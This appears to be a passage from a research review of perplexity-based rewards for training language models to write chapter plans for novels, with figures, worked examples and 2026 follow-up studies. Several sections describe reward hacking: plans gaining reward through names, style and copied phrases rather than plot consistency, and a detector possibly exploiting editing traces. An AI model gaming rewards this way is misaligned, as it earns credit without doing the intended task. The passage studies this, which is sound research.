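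The questions about plot and characters, which cover whether events follow logically and whether characters are believable and consistent, come closest to measuring long-range consistency. On these, trained plans did no better than having no plan, while untrained plans did clearly better. Yet trained plans did better than untrained ones when the two were compared directly, so the samples are probably too small to be conclusive. Still, trained plans' large gains over no plan in creativity and language are what we would expect if the reward mainly improved wording and tone.

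Gurung and Lapata say that the effect was stronger in science fiction and fantasy. The perplexity gains support this, at 1.68% for science fiction, 1.11% for fantasy, 0.91% for romance and 0.60% for historical fiction. The raters' choices support it only for science fiction, where raters preferred the trained plans to no plan by 5 to 0, with all five comparisons from one book. Raters split 4 to 4 on fantasy and 2 to 2 on romance, and preferred the trained plans by 6 to 2 on historical fiction. Some books were counted under two genres.

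Across 60 comparisons, the perplexity gain correlated with the raters' preferences at 0.33, so it carries some information about quality. With a 3-billion-parameter model, trained plans beat no plan by only 9 to 8 overall.

### How much a forgotten death costs

This reward could favour long-range consistency because authors usually keep track of their stories. Suppose Tom dies in chapter 5. He has no lines in the real chapter 12, so a plan in which he comes to dinner makes the generator give more probability to words that aren't there and less to the real chapter. The reward can therefore penalise a contradiction at any distance without anyone having to notice it, as long as the background mentions Tom's death.

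But the penalty for contradicting the story may be tiny. Suppose chapter 12 has 2,500 tokens and mentions Tom only once, when someone visits his grave. A plan that includes his death raises the probability of "grave" from 2% to 50% and changes nothing else. The improvement is 0.13%, which gets a reward of 0.5. A second plan, in which Tom is alive, lowers the probability of "grave" to 0.1% but matches the book's tone so well that every other token becomes 1.5% more probable. Its improvement is 1.36%, which gets a reward of 0.9.

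Facts that shape a whole scene raise the reward much more. If a plan correctly puts the characters on a boat and triples the probability of 30 words such as "deck" and "sail", the improvement is 1.3%. The reward should therefore help more with who is present and where they are than with a detail mentioned once, such as an eye colour. The reward also measures only what the plan adds to the background. If the character notes already say that Tom is dead, repeating this in the plan may add almost nothing to the reward.

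Research suggests that distant text improves prediction only slightly on average. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave three language models increasing amounts of the preceding text from six books. Extending that text from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered one model's average loss from 2.024 to 2.015, which reduced perplexity by about 0.9%. Predictions improved most for nouns and adjectives, and they tended to improve more when the added text repeated the phrase a token belonged to. Names and stock phrases would fit that pattern, but so would places and objects. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that a model limited to 4,096 tokens had about the same perplexity as models built for far longer texts, and that perplexity was a poor guide to performance on most long-text understanding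 tasks.

Gurung and Lapata do not report which words in the real chapters became more probable, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from plot facts and how much from names and style. They could test this by changing one fact in a plan, such as whether Tom is alive, and measuring how much the improvement falls.

The reported data on the trained policy's outputs give reason for doubt. Before training, 39% of the three-word runs in its reasoning and plans also occurred in the background; after training, 70% did. Copying can help consistency, because a copied fact is usually correct, but it also gives the generator more of the book's names and phrases.

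One of their examples shows that a plan can get the timing of events badly wrong and still earn the full reward. In chapter 10 of *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, a group of girls cast a spell that makes a doctor vomit. The untrained policy's plan retells these events in order and improves perplexity by 1.50%. The trained policy's plan also describes the spell, but its closing summary jumps ahead to a woman's reunion with her daughter, events that presumably come from the sketch of the whole book. It states four times that the chapter ends "with a sense of closure", yet it improves perplexity by 2.58%. The generator's chapters did not become noticeably more repetitive after this training, probably because the generator never changed.

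### Good chapters the author did not write

As with BLEU, a plan for an excellent chapter can earn no reward if the author wrote a different chapter. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a perplexity reward as measuring support for one continuation without assuming that it is the only valid story. That describes the formula fairly, but support for any other story still earns no credit. The synopsis reduces the problem by giving the policy the events the author chose.

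Differences in wording affect this reward less than they affect BLEU, because a plan can make an event more probable without using the author's words. But they still matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of rewards for checkable tasks, reports that rewards based on the probability of a reference answer give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

### Subtracting the gain on another book

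Gurung and Lapata later found that their reward encouraged generic writing advice. With a third researcher, they changed it in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) to

R = I(real next chapter) − 0.5 · I(random chapter from another book)

Every plan in a GRPO group is scored on the real chapter and the same random chapter. A generic plan that improves both by 1.5% gets a reward of 0.75. A specific plan that improves the real chapter by 1.2% and has no effect on the random one gets 1.2, although it would have ranked below the generic plan under the old formula.

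The share of distinct words in the final plans nearly tripled, from 0.046 to 0.136. For a chapter of *The God of the Woods*, the old reward produced a plan with sentences such as "The chapter is an important chapter in the story". In the plan produced under the new reward, an officer questions Louise in a holding cell and tells her who has accused her. Raters again preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans to those written from the untrained model's plans.

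The change removes part of the reward for advice that suits any novel. It still doesn't separate facts from names and style, because a plan full of the right names helps with the real chapter and hardly at all with a different book. Gurung and colleagues suggest subtracting the gain on another chapter of the same book instead, but warn that this might discourage the policy from mentioning true facts about characters who appear in both chapters.

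They also trained the same Qwen model to detect whether a short story contains a planted continuity error, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy rose from 57% to 89%. With an added length penalty, one version reached 94% while writing only six tokens on average. It may compare the facts without writing out the comparison, but it may also have learned to recognise traces that a language model leaves when it edits a story to plant an error. If so, a model can use stylistic cues to earn even a reward for detecting contradictions.

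### Likelihood rewards in 2026

Two studies from 2026 support the use of likelihood as a reward for long texts, but neither tests story consistency.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on mathematical proofs and general instructions. Rewards based on the raw probability of a long reference answer failed, because that probability is practically zero whatever the model writes beforehand. The log-probability worked, but only about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. One likely reason is that the training also teaches the model to predict the reference directly, so it can improve without reasoning. This limit may not apply to Gurung and Lapata's method, because its generator is fixed and only a better plan can raise the reward.

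*OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to creative writing. The policy reasons and then writes a response. One part of the reward is the share of other outputs in the group that make a reference response less probable than the scored output does. The other part counts the points where the policy reconsiders, marked by words such as "wait", and so makes the reference more probable. Jiang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate good reasoning, then compared this reward with a rubric reward.

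| Training | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench | HelloBench, text generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.25 | 75.08 | 37.12 |
| Imitation | 71.92 | 76.63 | 41.96 |
| Imitation, then rubric reward | 71.47 | 76.40 | 45.06 |
| Imitation, then likelihood reward | 72.89 | 78.19 | 49.79 |

The likelihood reward did better than the rubric on all three benchmarks, without needing a judge during training. But most of the gain on Creative Writing V3 came from imitation. The likelihood reward added only one more point, less than the reported standard deviation of about two points. The HelloBench scores vary by around ten points. All these scores came from LLM judges, and none measures the number of contradictions.
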